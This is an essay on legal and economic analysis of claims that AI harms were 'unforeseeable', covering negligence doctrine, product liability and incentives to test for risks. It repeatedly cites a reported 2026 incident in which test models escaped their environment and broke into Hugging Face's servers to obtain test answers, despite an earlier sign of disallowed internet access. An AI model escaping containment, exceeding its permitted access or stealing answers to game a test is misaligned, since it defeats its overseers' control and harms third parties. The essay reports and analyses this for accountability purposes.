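# Calling AI Harms Unforeseeable After the Fact: Incentives, Evidence and the Recording of Warnings

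## What it means to call a harm unforeseeable

After an AI system causes harm, the organisation behind it often says that nobody could have seen it coming. A claim of surprise is a statement, made after a harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, unexpected or unprecedented. Such a claim may be true, and there may also have been a prior warning, which is a dated statement, made before the harm, that this kind of harm could happen. Comparing the two is difficult because people use the words in these claims loosely, and because whether an event was predictable can depend on how it is described.

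Developers, the organisations that build or train AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them, such as carmakers, hospitals and government agencies, both claim that harms were unforeseeable. A regulator that approved a system, or never examined it, also has a reason to make this claim, since it could not have prevented a harm that nobody could foresee. They make these claims to courts, which decide who pays; legislatures, which may write new rules; investors; and the public, which has to decide whether to keep trusting them.

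One recent case involved most of these audiences. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, announced that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists the inquiries that followed, by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Customers and investors were also reading OpenAI's account. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that OpenAI's apology also served as an advertisement, because it described the failure as one of models that were too capable and did not mention negligence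 or a badly configured test environment.

A US negligence claim, which seeks to hold a defendant liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, fails if the court finds the harm unforeseeable. Strict liability does not require proof of a failure to take care, so a claim of surprise usually helps the defendant less. A prior warning that an institution never published may come to light during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents.

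### Five words that people mix up

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent schedule its operations. The agent moves an urgent heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. (This example is adapted from Abungu's 2026 article on US negligence law, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*.) The hospital could describe the death with any of five words, but each would be a different claim, and refuting it would take different evidence.

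| Word | What the claim is about | What would refute it in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen | What people in or near the institution predicted | A ward clerk's email from March, predicting that the agent would drop urgent patients |
| Unforeseeable | What a reasonable person in the institution's position should have anticipated | Proof that careful hospitals were already checking their scheduling software for this fault |
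| Unintended | What anyone was aiming at | An instruction to put profitable operations first, whatever the urgency |
| Unexpected | How likely people thought it was | An internal estimate that the agent would misplace one urgent patient a month |
| Unprecedented | What had happened before | A report of the same failure at another hospital |

A harm can be foreseeable even though nobody foresaw it, because nobody looked for it. Less often, someone foresees, through luck or unusual skill, a harm that a reasonable person would have missed. People can also foresee an event without expecting it. The hospital's managers, for example, might have listed misranking as a risk but thought it would almost never happen.

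"Unprecedented" is the weakest of the five as a defence, because it concerns only the past. Engineers predict many of the first accidents with new technologies. OpenAI used the word in a statement that also called break-ins by AI agents "something we expect to become more commonplace". OpenAI wrote that after the event, so it doesn't prove what the company expected in June, but it does show that calling an event unprecedented settles little about whether people could have foreseen it. Companies with something to defend are not the only ones to use this vocabulary. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written by two lawyers about gaps in reporting rules, also describes the models as acting in "unanticipated ways", without specifying who had failed to anticipate them.

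The documents that developers publish offer large-scale evidence of the gap between foreseen and foreseeable harms. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that accompany AI models on Hugging Face, and extracted about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk. They compared these with a repository of risks that researchers had identified and with a database of real incidents. Developers wrote mostly about technical matters such as bias and safety, while researchers gave more weight to broader social risks. If a risk is on the researchers' list but missing from a developer's card, it may have been foreseeable without the developer foreseeing it. But the developer may also have thought of the risk and left it off the card.

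### Category and mechanism

In a more detailed version of the case, the heart patient who dies was transferred from another hospital, whose software records urgency in a free-text note. The agent looks for urgency in a coded field, finds it empty and treats the case as routine. In the same week, a software update makes the agent schedule the operating rooms more tightly, so it groups short operations together and delays the patient's long operation by eight days. The nurse who normally reads the whole list is on leave, and her stand-in reads only that day's page.

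Nobody could have written down that chain of errors in advance, but anyone who had run a waiting list could have written "the agent will misrank patients". The category of harm is foreseeable even though the mechanism is not. Suppose 2,000 such chains are possible, each independent and each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. A person who bet against any single chain would nearly always win, but the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent.

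Abungu therefore expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms, while defendants may argue that the particular chain of events was too remote or novel. In the hospital case, Abungu expects the developer to argue that the error arose from an interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and that no reasonable developer could have anticipated that precise failure. That may be true, but Abungu would have courts ask instead whether that category of harm was foreseeable, at least when they decide whether the developer owed the patient a duty of care.

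Plaintiffs can also describe a harm too broadly. "The agent will make mistakes" is true of every agent, and if that were enough, no harm would ever be unforeseeable. It is better to choose a description that somebody could have acted on. Abungu traces the legal requirement of foreseeability to a similar idea, that people cannot take precautions against a risk they don't know about. "The agent will make mistakes" suggests no particular precaution, but "the agent will misrank urgent patients" suggests that a doctor should read the lower half of the list every morning. A doctor who did so would probably have caught this patient, whatever chain of errors put her there. Not knowing how an error would arise is therefore a poor excuse for omitting a precaution that works regardless.

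The Hugging Face break-in also has a mechanism and a category. OpenAI's models reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in third-party software that, according to OpenAI, nobody had known about. That mechanism was hard to name in advance. As for the category, Hugging Face wrote on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible, that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", as the broadcaster KQED reported. That scenario was an attack by an AI agent. A forecast that a developer's own model would be the attacker, during a test, is narrower, and Hugging Face's remark does not show that anyone had made it.

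### "Unintended" and "unanticipated"

The American sociologist Robert Merton began the study of this subject in 1936 with an article on the "unanticipated consequences" of purposive action, in which he examined why people who act for a purpose fail to foresee the other effects of their action. Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, group his answers under ignorance, error and ideological blindness. Merton called the last of these the "imperious immediacy of interest", by which he meant that people want the immediate result so much that they don't think about the others. For example, a team in a hurry to launch the scheduling agent may never ask what it does with transferred patients. The team would then be sincerely surprised by a harm that was foreseeable.

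Later writers mostly replaced Merton's "unanticipated consequences" with "unintended consequences". The policy analyst Frank de Zwart objected to this in 2015. Nobody can intend what they do not anticipate, so every unanticipated consequence is also unintended, but people can anticipate consequences they do not intend. A doctor who prescribes a drug anticipates its side effects and accepts them for the sake of the cure, but does not intend them. Using "unintended" to mean "unanticipated" obscures such cases, in which somebody weighed a harm and decided to go ahead. De Zwart thought the confusion suited both scholars, who get to reveal harms that policymakers supposedly missed, and policymakers, who escape an argument about a choice they made knowingly. *Differentiating Unintended Consequences from Unanticipated Ones* (Singh and Kotasthane, 2017) proposes a modified version of the distinction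 for policy work.

Parvin and Pollock extend the criticism to the design of technology. They describe a conversation about a "smart city" system that would clear traffic for ambulances. One speaker raises mass surveillance, the danger that hackers could disable a whole city at once, and the patient who reaches the hospital sooner but then waits there for hours. The other, an enthusiast for the system, replies that there are always unintended consequences, which ends the discussion. The enthusiast has acknowledged the warnings and dismissed them before any harm has happened. If the harms later occurred, the enthusiast could honestly call them unintended but not unanticipated.

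The conversation is a composite of the two writers' own encounters, so it illustrates a habit but doesn't show how common it is. De Zwart also conceded that whether policymakers foresaw a given harm needs testing case by case. Saying "we never intended this" about an AI harm therefore doesn't establish whether anyone foresaw it.

### Four explanations of a claim of surprise

When an institution says a harm surprised it, the surprise may be real, or the institution may have known and be denying it. Someone inside may have known without the warning reaching the people who decided. Observers who know the outcome may also overrate how predictable it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. More than one of these can be true in a single case. A chief executive may be surprised by something an engineer predicted in writing, while journalists exaggerate how clear the prediction was. Real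 surprise and hindsight bias tend to occur together, because hindsight bias makes a true claim of surprise look like a lie.

A lack of prior warnings in the institution's files is only weak evidence that the harm surprised it, since people may not have looked for risks or may not have written down what they found. Better evidence comes from outsiders who had similar information and no stake in the outcome. If independent experts listed the risks of hospital scheduling agents a year earlier and none mentioned misranking, the hospital's claim that it did not foresee misranking becomes much more credible. Behaviour is also evidence, since managers who privately expected the failure would be very unlikely to put their own relatives on the agent's list.

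Some legal scholars think AI makes real surprises common. One of them, Yavar Bathaee, argues, as Abungu reports, that if a system's developers cannot foresee what it will do, it is hard to see how the law can expect a "reasonable person" to. Abungu replies that developers choose opaque designs because they perform better, so the unpredictability is their own doing. This is a strong answer to a developer who pleads that the system is unpredictable by nature, because that developer admits having known it might do something nobody had planned. It is a weaker reason to think that anyone could have named the particular kind of harm in advance.

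To establish denial, an investigator needs proof that the institution actually knew of the danger. A warning somewhere in its files is not enough, because the proof has to connect the prediction to the people who made the decision or later called the harm unforeseeable. Such proof could be minutes of a meeting where they discussed the warning, a reply to the email that contained it, or a contract clause that shifts the cost of exactly this failure to the customer. De Zwart's example is the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied how American presidents made their decisions about the war, found that specialists had told them in striking detail what would follow, contrary to the popular account that they stumbled into it one small step at a time.

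A lost warning leaves different evidence, because someone wrote the prediction down and an investigator can trace who received it and where it stopped. The reason it stopped matters just as much. The warning may have been overlooked among hundreds of other messages, or a manager may have made it known that such messages were unwelcome. The second case is closer to strategic ignorance, which means avoiding information because having it would create an obligation or blame. A lost warning does not necessarily excuse the institution, because the law can attribute constructive knowledge to it, treating it as knowing what it should have found out.

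The OpenAI case is hard to classify even though the dates are known. Nguyen and colleagues report, from the company's own disclosures, that an internal team saw an agent gain disallowed internet access on 26 May, some six weeks before the break-in, and did not shut the work down. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these were not unforeseeable "escapes". (OpenAI's July statement had said "unprecedented", which is a different claim.) The dates show that the company had some sign of trouble, but they are consistent with either a warning that never reached senior people or a decision by people who understood the risk and accepted it. Hindsight may also affect the judgement, because unauthorised internet access is not yet a break-in at another company, and it looks much more like the prelude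 to one to a reader who knows what happened in July. What the team wrote on 26 May about where the access might lead would be more useful evidence than the date.

An investigator can test for hindsight fairly directly by giving the file as it stood before the harm to qualified people who do not know the outcome, and asking them what they expect to happen. It also helps to look at the warnings that came to nothing. After the break-in, Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, described a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Many different events would have seemed to vindicate a warning that broad, so it is weak evidence that this one was predictable. The weight of the ward clerk's email in March likewise depends on the other warnings the hospital received about the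 agent that year. The managers have a lot to explain if the email was one of three, but their surprise is much easier to believe if it was one of 400, all equally urgent in tone and nearly all mistaken.

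## How courts decide what was foreseeable

If the heart patient's family sued for negligence in a US court, the court might have to decide three separate times whether her death was foreseeable. Negligence is a tort, or civil wrong. In most states, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused an injury, and that it was also the "proximate" cause, meaning close enough to the injury for liability to be fair. Foreseeability plays a different role in duty, breach and proximate cause. *Purging Foreseeability* (Cardi, 2005) mentions a law professor who teaches that courts have bent the word so far that it might as well be "strawberry shortcake", and tries to separate the three roles.

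### Duty, breach and proximate cause

A judge decides whether there was a duty, which in the hospital case means whether the hospital, or the developer of its scheduling agent, had to take reasonable care to avoid harming patients like this one. Most courts are more willing to find a duty when the injury was more foreseeable. A defendant that wins on this point never faces a jury, and if it wins early enough, there is usually no discovery either. The ward clerk's email would then stay in the hospital's files, and nobody outside could compare it with the hospital's claim that it was surprised.

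The jury usually decides whether there was a breach, by comparing what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done. According to Cardi, the comparison takes into account how likely an injury looked beforehand, how severe the foreseeable injuries were, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent them. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand turned this into a formula, in a case about a runaway barge. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the loss without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose the hospital would have to spend $60,000 a year to have a doctor read the lower half of the operating list every morning, and a fatal misranking counts as a loss of $5 million. If a reasonable hospital would have put the yearly chance of a fatal misranking at 1 in 50, the expected loss is $100,000, and leaving out the doctor is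 negligent. At 1 in 500, the expected loss is $10,000, and leaving out the doctor is not negligent. The jury has to estimate that probability as it would have looked to people who did not know the patient would die.

A court can find a breach even if nobody could have foreseen the particular harm that occurred. Cardi imagines two friends who drink the same amount and each pass out while driving home. One knocks down a mailbox, and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. The second driver will pay far more in damages, but the two are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

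The jury usually decides proximate cause too, and here the particular injury matters again. Jurors ask whether it was of the same general nature as the risk that made the conduct careless. Abungu explains that a plaintiff can lose at this stage if the type of injury was unforeseeable, if it came about through an unexpected chain of events, or if the victim was outside the zone of foreseeable danger. But courts can interpret foreseeability broadly. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the cab. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

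### Two true descriptions of one accident

American law students learn about foreseeability from an accident at a railway station (*Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*; Cardozo, 1928). A man carrying a small parcel jumped aboard a moving train and seemed about to fall. One guard reached out to help him in, another pushed him from behind, and the parcel fell onto the rails. It was wrapped in newspaper and contained fireworks, which exploded. The shock threw down some scales at the other end of the platform, injuring Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting for a different train. She won in the lower courts, but New York's highest court ruled against her by four votes to three.

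In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928), Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals held that the railroad owed Palsgraf no duty, because nothing about the parcel its guards dislodged from a passenger's arms suggested any danger to a person standing so far away. Quoting an earlier case, he accepted that a defendant need not have notice of "the particular method in which an accident would occur" if a prudent person could see that an accident was possible. But the guards could not see that she was at risk at all. The judges later refused to rehear the case, adding that she would have lost even if she had stood nearer, since the guards did not know that the parcel held explosives. That reasoning suits guards, who have no business looking inside a passenger's parcel, but an AI developer would find it harder to use because it built the system itself.

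Judge William Andrews dissented. He thought everyone owes the whole world a duty not to threaten other people's safety unreasonably, so anyone injured by a careless act may sue. Proximate cause then determines how far liability extends. On his view, a person can be liable even for unforeseeable consequences, provided they are closely enough connected to the careless act.

*Foreseeability Conventions* (Witt and Savige, 2023) traces the disagreement to how each judge described the facts. It was probably not foreseeable that helping a passenger with an ordinary-looking parcel would set off fireworks and hurt a woman many feet away, but it was almost certainly foreseeable that careless railroad staff might injure passengers on the platform. Both descriptions are true, and each judge chose the one that fitted his conclusion. The law professor Clarence Morris had argued in 1952 that a few accidents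 are so typical or so freakish that their description hardly matters, but that in the large middle group, a detailed account makes the accident unforeseeable and a general account makes it foreseeable. He found no legal rule for choosing between them.

The flaming-rat case, *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels*, had the opposite outcome on facts at least as odd. Daniels was cleaning a machine with gasoline in an eight-by-ten-foot room that contained a gas heater with a pilot light, according to Abnormal Use's *The Flaming Rat Case*. Gasoline dripped onto a rat living inside the machine, the rat ran towards the heater's open flame, and the explosion killed Daniels, according to Fletcher Law Office's *Rat on Fire*. His family sued his employer and won at trial, and the Supreme Court of Mississippi upheld the verdict in 1949. Although no employer could have predicted the rat, any employer could have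 predicted that gasoline fumes and an open flame in a small room might cause a fire, and the obvious precaution of turning off the heater would have worked whatever carried the flame.

If everything depends on how a harm is described, people may see little reason to respect the result. Witt and Savige answer that courts have developed conventions, some for how general a description a judge should use and others for treating a whole class of harms as foreseeable or unforeseeable. Their main example began in Buffalo in January 1959, when ice tore a badly moored cargo ship loose. It struck a second ship, and both drifted into a drawbridge whose operator had left early for a tavern. The wreck dammed the river and flooded factories for three miles upstream. Judge Henry Friendly asked whether owners of riverside property were foreseeable victims of a badly moored ship, which they plainly were,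 rather than whether anyone could have foreseen this sequence of events. He also said that a patient whose doctor could not cross the broken bridge would have no claim, however foreseeable that loss might have been.

Courts have had little time to develop conventions like these for AI. The legal scholar Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, whom Abungu cites, say it is unclear how courts will decide which injuries are unforeseeable in AI cases. History gives some reason to expect that courts will come to treat more harms as foreseeable. In 1866 New York's highest court held that a fire spreading from one building to the next was not an "expected result" of carelessly starting it. Over the following century, as Witt and Savige recount, large companies and their insurers dealt with so many accidents that they could predict the rate of harms that had looked like freak events to an individual.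 A developer whose agent runs the operating lists of 500 hospitals is in the insurers' position. It may not know which patient the agent will misrank, but it can expect that the agent will misrank at least one.

### Taking foreseeability out of duty

*The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf* (Cardi, 2011), as reported by Abungu, surveyed how courts in every US jurisdiction decide whether a duty exists. Almost all courts consider foreseeability, and many call it the most important factor. But they disagree about what has to be foreseeable. Roughly equal shares look at the harm, at harm to the particular plaintiff, at the risk, or at foreseeability in general. Most examine the particular plaintiff's injury or risk in detail. Others say they ask whether the injury belongs to a class of risk, but often go back to those details to decide whether it does. Only a handful consistently ask whether the defendant's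 conduct created some general kind of danger. Courts in at least 36 jurisdictions also name public policy as a central factor.

In his 2005 article, Cardi had already objected to this use of foreseeability, arguing that the concept is so flexible that judges treat like cases differently, and that it lets them decide questions that belong to the jury. A judge who finds no duty because the risk was too remote has in effect decided that the defendant behaved reasonably, which is a question of breach. To decide breach directly, the judge would have to conclude that no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff, which is a much harder test to meet.

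The Restatement (Third) of Torts takes foreseeability out of the question of duty and makes it part of breach and proximate cause. Restatements are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, and they bind a court only if it adopts them. Under section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care. A court may make exceptions only for special reasons of principle or policy, which it should state openly. Under section 29, on proximate cause, the plaintiff need only have suffered the general sort of harm that made the conduct risky. Arizona, Wisconsin, Kentucky and New Mexico are among the states that have taken foreseeability out of duty, but Abungu finds that most states have kept it. Scholars also disagree, and Golanski (2012), who wanted to rehabilitate foreseeability, wrote of "duty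 wars".

The practical effect of the change is uncertain. Cardi expected it to alter few outcomes, because judges would dismiss much the same cases on other grounds. Kentucky's experience suggests a larger effect. Abungu reports that its courts gave up the detailed approach mainly because judges had too often granted defendants summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

### Opacity by nature or by choice

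Much of the earlier scholarship on AI and liability held that autonomous systems don't fit these tests. Yavar Bathaee argued that nobody can expect a reasonable person to foresee what the developers themselves cannot, and many others made similar arguments. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argued that a plaintiff who cannot retrace how a system reached its decision cannot prove fault or causation. They added that developers who cannot list the ways a system might do harm cannot know which tests or precautions would be enough. Mark Chinen argued that it is hard to connect an injury with anybody's fault when many people contribute to such a system and it can keep changing. He called for a fundamental rethinking of how the law assigns liability, rather than concluding that developers should escape it.

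Abungu's reply that developers chose the unpredictability applies to autonomy as well as opacity, because engineers also choose to give a system a goal and let it work out how to reach it. Abungu therefore proposes that, at the duty stage, courts treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as foreseeable by its developer. ("Misalignment" means that the agent pursues something its developers or users did not want.) In Witt and Savige's terms, this would be a new convention, of the kind that settles a whole class of cases at once.

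The proposal's effect would depend on the state. Oregon's courts already presume a duty in practice, so the proposal would change nothing there. In Iowa and Nebraska, which follow the Restatement, the developer of the scheduling agent could still argue that the social value of AI in hospitals is a policy reason to find no duty. Abungu would reject that argument and reserve such exceptions for extraordinary matters such as national security. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, and a developer there might win without a trial by showing that nobody could have anticipated this exact scheduling error. Under Abungu's rule, the family's case would go to a jury, which would consider whether the developer had designed and tested the agent with reasonable care.

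Abungu considers several objections to the premise that developers chose opacity. One is that opacity may simply be a property of complex systems. Abungu answers that simpler, more transparent models exist and that developers pass them over because they are less accurate. Another is that developers would be unlikely to spend heavily on research into how their models work if they had traded that understanding away. Abungu regards this research as a repair carried out afterwards. A third is that the whole industry builds systems this way, but US courts have long held that an industry's common practice can be careless.

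The first of these answers is too strong. Hand-written rules could perhaps schedule operations, but they could not do most of what people buy AI agents for. Abungu partly concedes this, writing that the choices that make agents opaque are also why the technology works. For the most capable systems, then, the developer's choice was whether to build and sell them at all. A developer can fairly bear some of the consequences of that choice, but this is close to strict liability.

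The most likely objection from judges is that the proposal would create unlimited liability, since developers might have to pay for every injury an agent causes if all such injuries are foreseeable. But the proposal covers only personal injury, not purely financial losses, and a plaintiff must prove more than a duty. The developer can still show that it took reasonable care, or that the harm was too remote from anything it did wrong. Abungu gives much the same answer to the worry that liability would discourage useful inventions.

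The tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating argue that requiring people to prevent harms they cannot foresee is unfair, and also pointless because nobody can take precautions against such harms. Abungu responds that foreseeability would still count at the later stages, that compensating injured people has value even when it prevents no harm, and that developers might take general precautions, such as using more transparent models where they can. The last reply is the most useful because general precautions work whatever mechanism causes the harm.

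Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch reach similar conclusions by other routes. Weil accepts that some failures are much harder to predict than others, especially complicated alignment failures and malicious misuse. He would still have courts hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk. He would apply this rule at proximate cause, where Abungu sees less need for reform. Herbosch, using economic analysis of law, thinks negligence needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul, so long as a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

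Describing the harm by category helps a plaintiff only if someone could have known about the category. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) concludes that the people who could foresee AI harms currently have the least incentive to do so. People predict one another fairly well because they share bodies, experiences and a culture, but they wrongly apply the same habits to machines that talk like people. In Rane's example, a system appeared to recognise wolves in photographs but was really recognising snow, because most of the wolf pictures used to train it had snowy backgrounds. A user who saw only correct answers would have had no reason to expect a mistake about a wolf on grass. The developers could have discovered the problem by testing for it, but testing costs money, and the results may give them something to disclose or repair.

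Rane wants legislators to require testing and disclosure, and courts to ask how responsibly each party acted on what it knew about the system. Courts would presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour. Developers could rebut that presumption by publishing full studies of how a model behaves, or by having outsiders test it on a representative sample of its real uses. A developer that looked for problems would be better off in court than one that did not. The paradox is probably weaker than its name suggests, because negligence law already treats a developer that failed to look as knowing what a proper search would have found. But the plaintiff then has to prove what that search would have found.

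### Liability without fault

Strict liability would avoid much of this argument, because the family would not have to show that the developer should have predicted the death. Supporters also think that injured people should be compensated whether or not anyone was careless, and that those who profit should bear the costs. David Vladeck made both points about autonomous machines in 2014. Weil adds that nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced systems reliably safe, so a developer can take every reasonable precaution and still impose a serious risk on other people. Under negligence, those people would bear the cost of that risk.

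US law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, and Weil would add training and deploying advanced AI. Under section 20 of the Restatement, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. The risk must still be foreseeable, but for the activity as a whole, and a developer that has published warnings about its own technology could hardly dispute that. The common use condition is a bigger obstacle. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, but the Restatement's commentary treats electricity lines as in common use because they reach nearly every building, even though a single company may run them. An opponent could argue that AI models are in common use for the same reason.

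Opponents also argue that strict liability treats careful and careless developers alike. It does for a single accident, but careful developers should have fewer accidents to pay for. Opponents add that strict liability would discourage beneficial uses, because the developer would pay for the harms while much of the benefit went to other people. That worry is reasonable for a hospital agent that saves more patients than it kills, though how far it holds depends on the economics of liability rules. Abungu's plan is a compromise that makes it easier for a case to reach a jury but leaves a careful developer with a defence.

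### Defective products

Product liability lies between negligence and strict liability, and some US courts have become willing to treat AI systems as products. Under US law, a manufacturer is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, meaning that an item departs from its intended design. But most complaints about AI would concern the design itself or a missing warning. In most states, the plaintiff must then usually show that a reasonable alternative design or warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

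Foreseeable risks include the risks of foreseeable misuse. In 1968 a federal appeals court held that a car manufacturer must take reasonable care to design for collisions because, although they are not an intended use of a car, they are an inevitable part of its normal use. A hospital that leaves its scheduling agent unsupervised for a week, against the instructions, may be misusing it just as predictably.

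A manufacturer may raise the state-of-the-art defence, arguing that nobody could have discovered the danger with the knowledge available at the time. Courts have limited this defence. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and required them to keep up with research and test their own products. In another asbestos case in 1982, New Jersey's highest court went further and refused to allow the defence in claims over missing warnings. Two years later, in a case about an antibiotic that discoloured children's teeth, it largely retreated from that position but still required manufacturers to prove that information about the danger had not been available.

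The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) now treats software, including AI, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it, but need not prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that this behaviour causes.

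The directive keeps a defence for manufacturers that can prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company cannot rely on its own staff's ignorance. In a case about the 1985 version, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice suggested that a manufacturer might be excused for missing a study that appeared only in Chinese, in a local journal in Manchuria. Under the new directive, the relevant period also includes any time the product remains in the manufacturer's control, for example because the manufacturer supplies its updates. A developer that keeps updating a model therefore cannot rely only on what people knew at its launch. Member states may abolish the defence for some products, or keep existing laws that exclude it.

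The defence would probably fail in the hospital case, because a test with the records of a few transferred patients would have shown that the agent ignores urgency when it appears in a free-text note. A claim against the hospital as a deployer would usually depend on national rules about fault, because the directive mainly covers manufacturers and those who import or sell their products.

The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition is partly circular, since it explains foreseeable misuse by foreseeable behaviour. The mention of other systems is more helpful. For example, a developer that sells a scheduling agent to hospitals ought to consider what happens when another hospital's software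 sends it a record in an unfamiliar form. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of such misuse in advance, so a provider that never considered it has broken a rule even if nobody is hurt.

### Where not knowing helps

In a negligence case, a defendant's actual knowledge can raise the standard of care but not lower it. Jurors ask what a reasonable person would have known, and if the defendant knew more, they take that into account. A developer that discovers an unusual danger and does nothing is more likely to be found negligent than one that reasonably never discovered it.

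Some rules go further and make the defendant's own knowledge decisive. Punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, generally require malice or conscious disregard of a danger. An old rule of maritime law limits a shipowner's liability to the value of the ship unless the owner was personally at fault or knew of the problem. This rule protected the owner of the runaway ship in Buffalo. As Witt and Savige recount, Judge Friendly found that George Steinbrenner, whose family owned the shipping company, knew nothing about the mooring and little about ships. That finding helped save the family from bankruptcy.

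| Legal test | Whose knowledge counts | Does the defendant's own ignorance help? |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | The defendant's | Yes |
| Duty, where courts examine the precise injury | A reasonable person's | Indirectly, because a failure that nobody has tested for or recorded looks novel |
| Breach | A reasonable person's, plus anything more the defendant knew | Not if a careful developer would have looked |
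| Proximate cause | A reasonable person's | Not if the general kind of harm was foreseeable |
| US claims over design or warnings | Usually an expert's | Rarely |
| EU defence for undiscoverable defects | The most advanced accessible to anyone | No, but the ignorance of the whole field does |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Nobody's, once the activity counts as abnormally dangerous | No |

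The EU defence leaves a gap for AI because a few companies have the best access to the most advanced models. If none of them studies a certain kind of failure, there may be no accessible knowledge of it anywhere, and each company can truthfully say so.

Proving what a defendant should have known is also difficult in practice. The family has to show what a careful developer would have found, and the best evidence is often the developer's own testing. The EU directive helps a little, since courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if it refuses, but a developer that ran no tests has no results to disclose.

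## What an institution gains or loses by knowing about a risk

A developer that runs no tests also saves the cost of testing. Whether it saves money overall depends on what it has to pay for when somebody is hurt. Economists have compared liability rules by working out what a purely self-interested firm would do under each.

Suppose the developer of the hospital's scheduling agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent has a hidden hazard, such as ignoring urgency notes about transferred patients. The hazard would cause 100 units of harm, or $5 million if one unit is $50,000. A perfect test costs 2. A fix, which the developer can design only after finding the hazard, costs 4 and removes the danger. A developer that tests expects to pay 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4. Without a test, the expected harm is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Testing saves 7.6 overall, but the developer will test only if it would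 otherwise expect to pay more than 2.4 of that 10 itself.

| What the developer is liable for | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only risks it knew about | 0 | 2.4 | No |
| All harm | 10 | 2.4 | Yes |
| What it should have found, if victims can prove this with probability q | 10q | 2.4 | Only if q is above 0.24 |

If the developer is liable only for risks it knows about, making the test cheaper would not give it a reason to test. Even if the test were free, the developer would pay 0.4 on average if it tested, because it might find a hazard and have to fix it, and nothing if it didn't test.

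US negligence law is closest to the rule in the bottom row. Every obstacle between an injury and a verdict lowers q. Suppose 80 per cent of the injured patients' families suspect the agent, 60 per cent of those find a lawyer, and 40 per cent of those can prove that a careful developer would have found the hazard. Then q is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.19, and the developer does not test. Rane is in effect describing a low q when she argues that the people best able to foresee AI harms have the least incentive to do so.

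Victims' claims may also all fail for the same reason. Civil courts usually require proof that a claim is more likely than not to be true. *Causation and Foreseeability*, an encyclopedia chapter by the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar, describes the "recurring misses" that result. A manufacturer with a 40 per cent chance of having caused each injury wins every case, although it probably caused 40 per cent of the injuries. Similarly, if nobody can show what a proper search would have found, q is close to zero for every patient.

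### When ignorance pays

The economist Steven Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed a party that does not know whether its activity is dangerous but can find out before deciding how much care to take. The party has no insurance and cares only about average costs, so a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 is no worse for it than a certain loss of 10. Shavell found that a party liable for all harm gathers the right amount of information and takes the right amount of care. A negligence rule can have the same result if courts treat a failure to become informed as negligent, however careful the party was in other ways. Bajtelsmit and Thistle, in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise these results and extend them to parties that dislike risk and can buy insurance.

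The result changes if courts require only the care that a party's actual information called for. Shavell's version of this rule is stricter than the one in the top row of the table, because a party that only suspects a danger must still take the precautions its suspicion justifies. Even so, a firm can save money by staying ignorant. Suppose a 10 per cent chance of danger justifies a warning label costing 1, while a confirmed danger justifies a redesign costing 30. An informed firm spends 3 on average and an uninformed one spends 1, so the firm would refuse even a free test.

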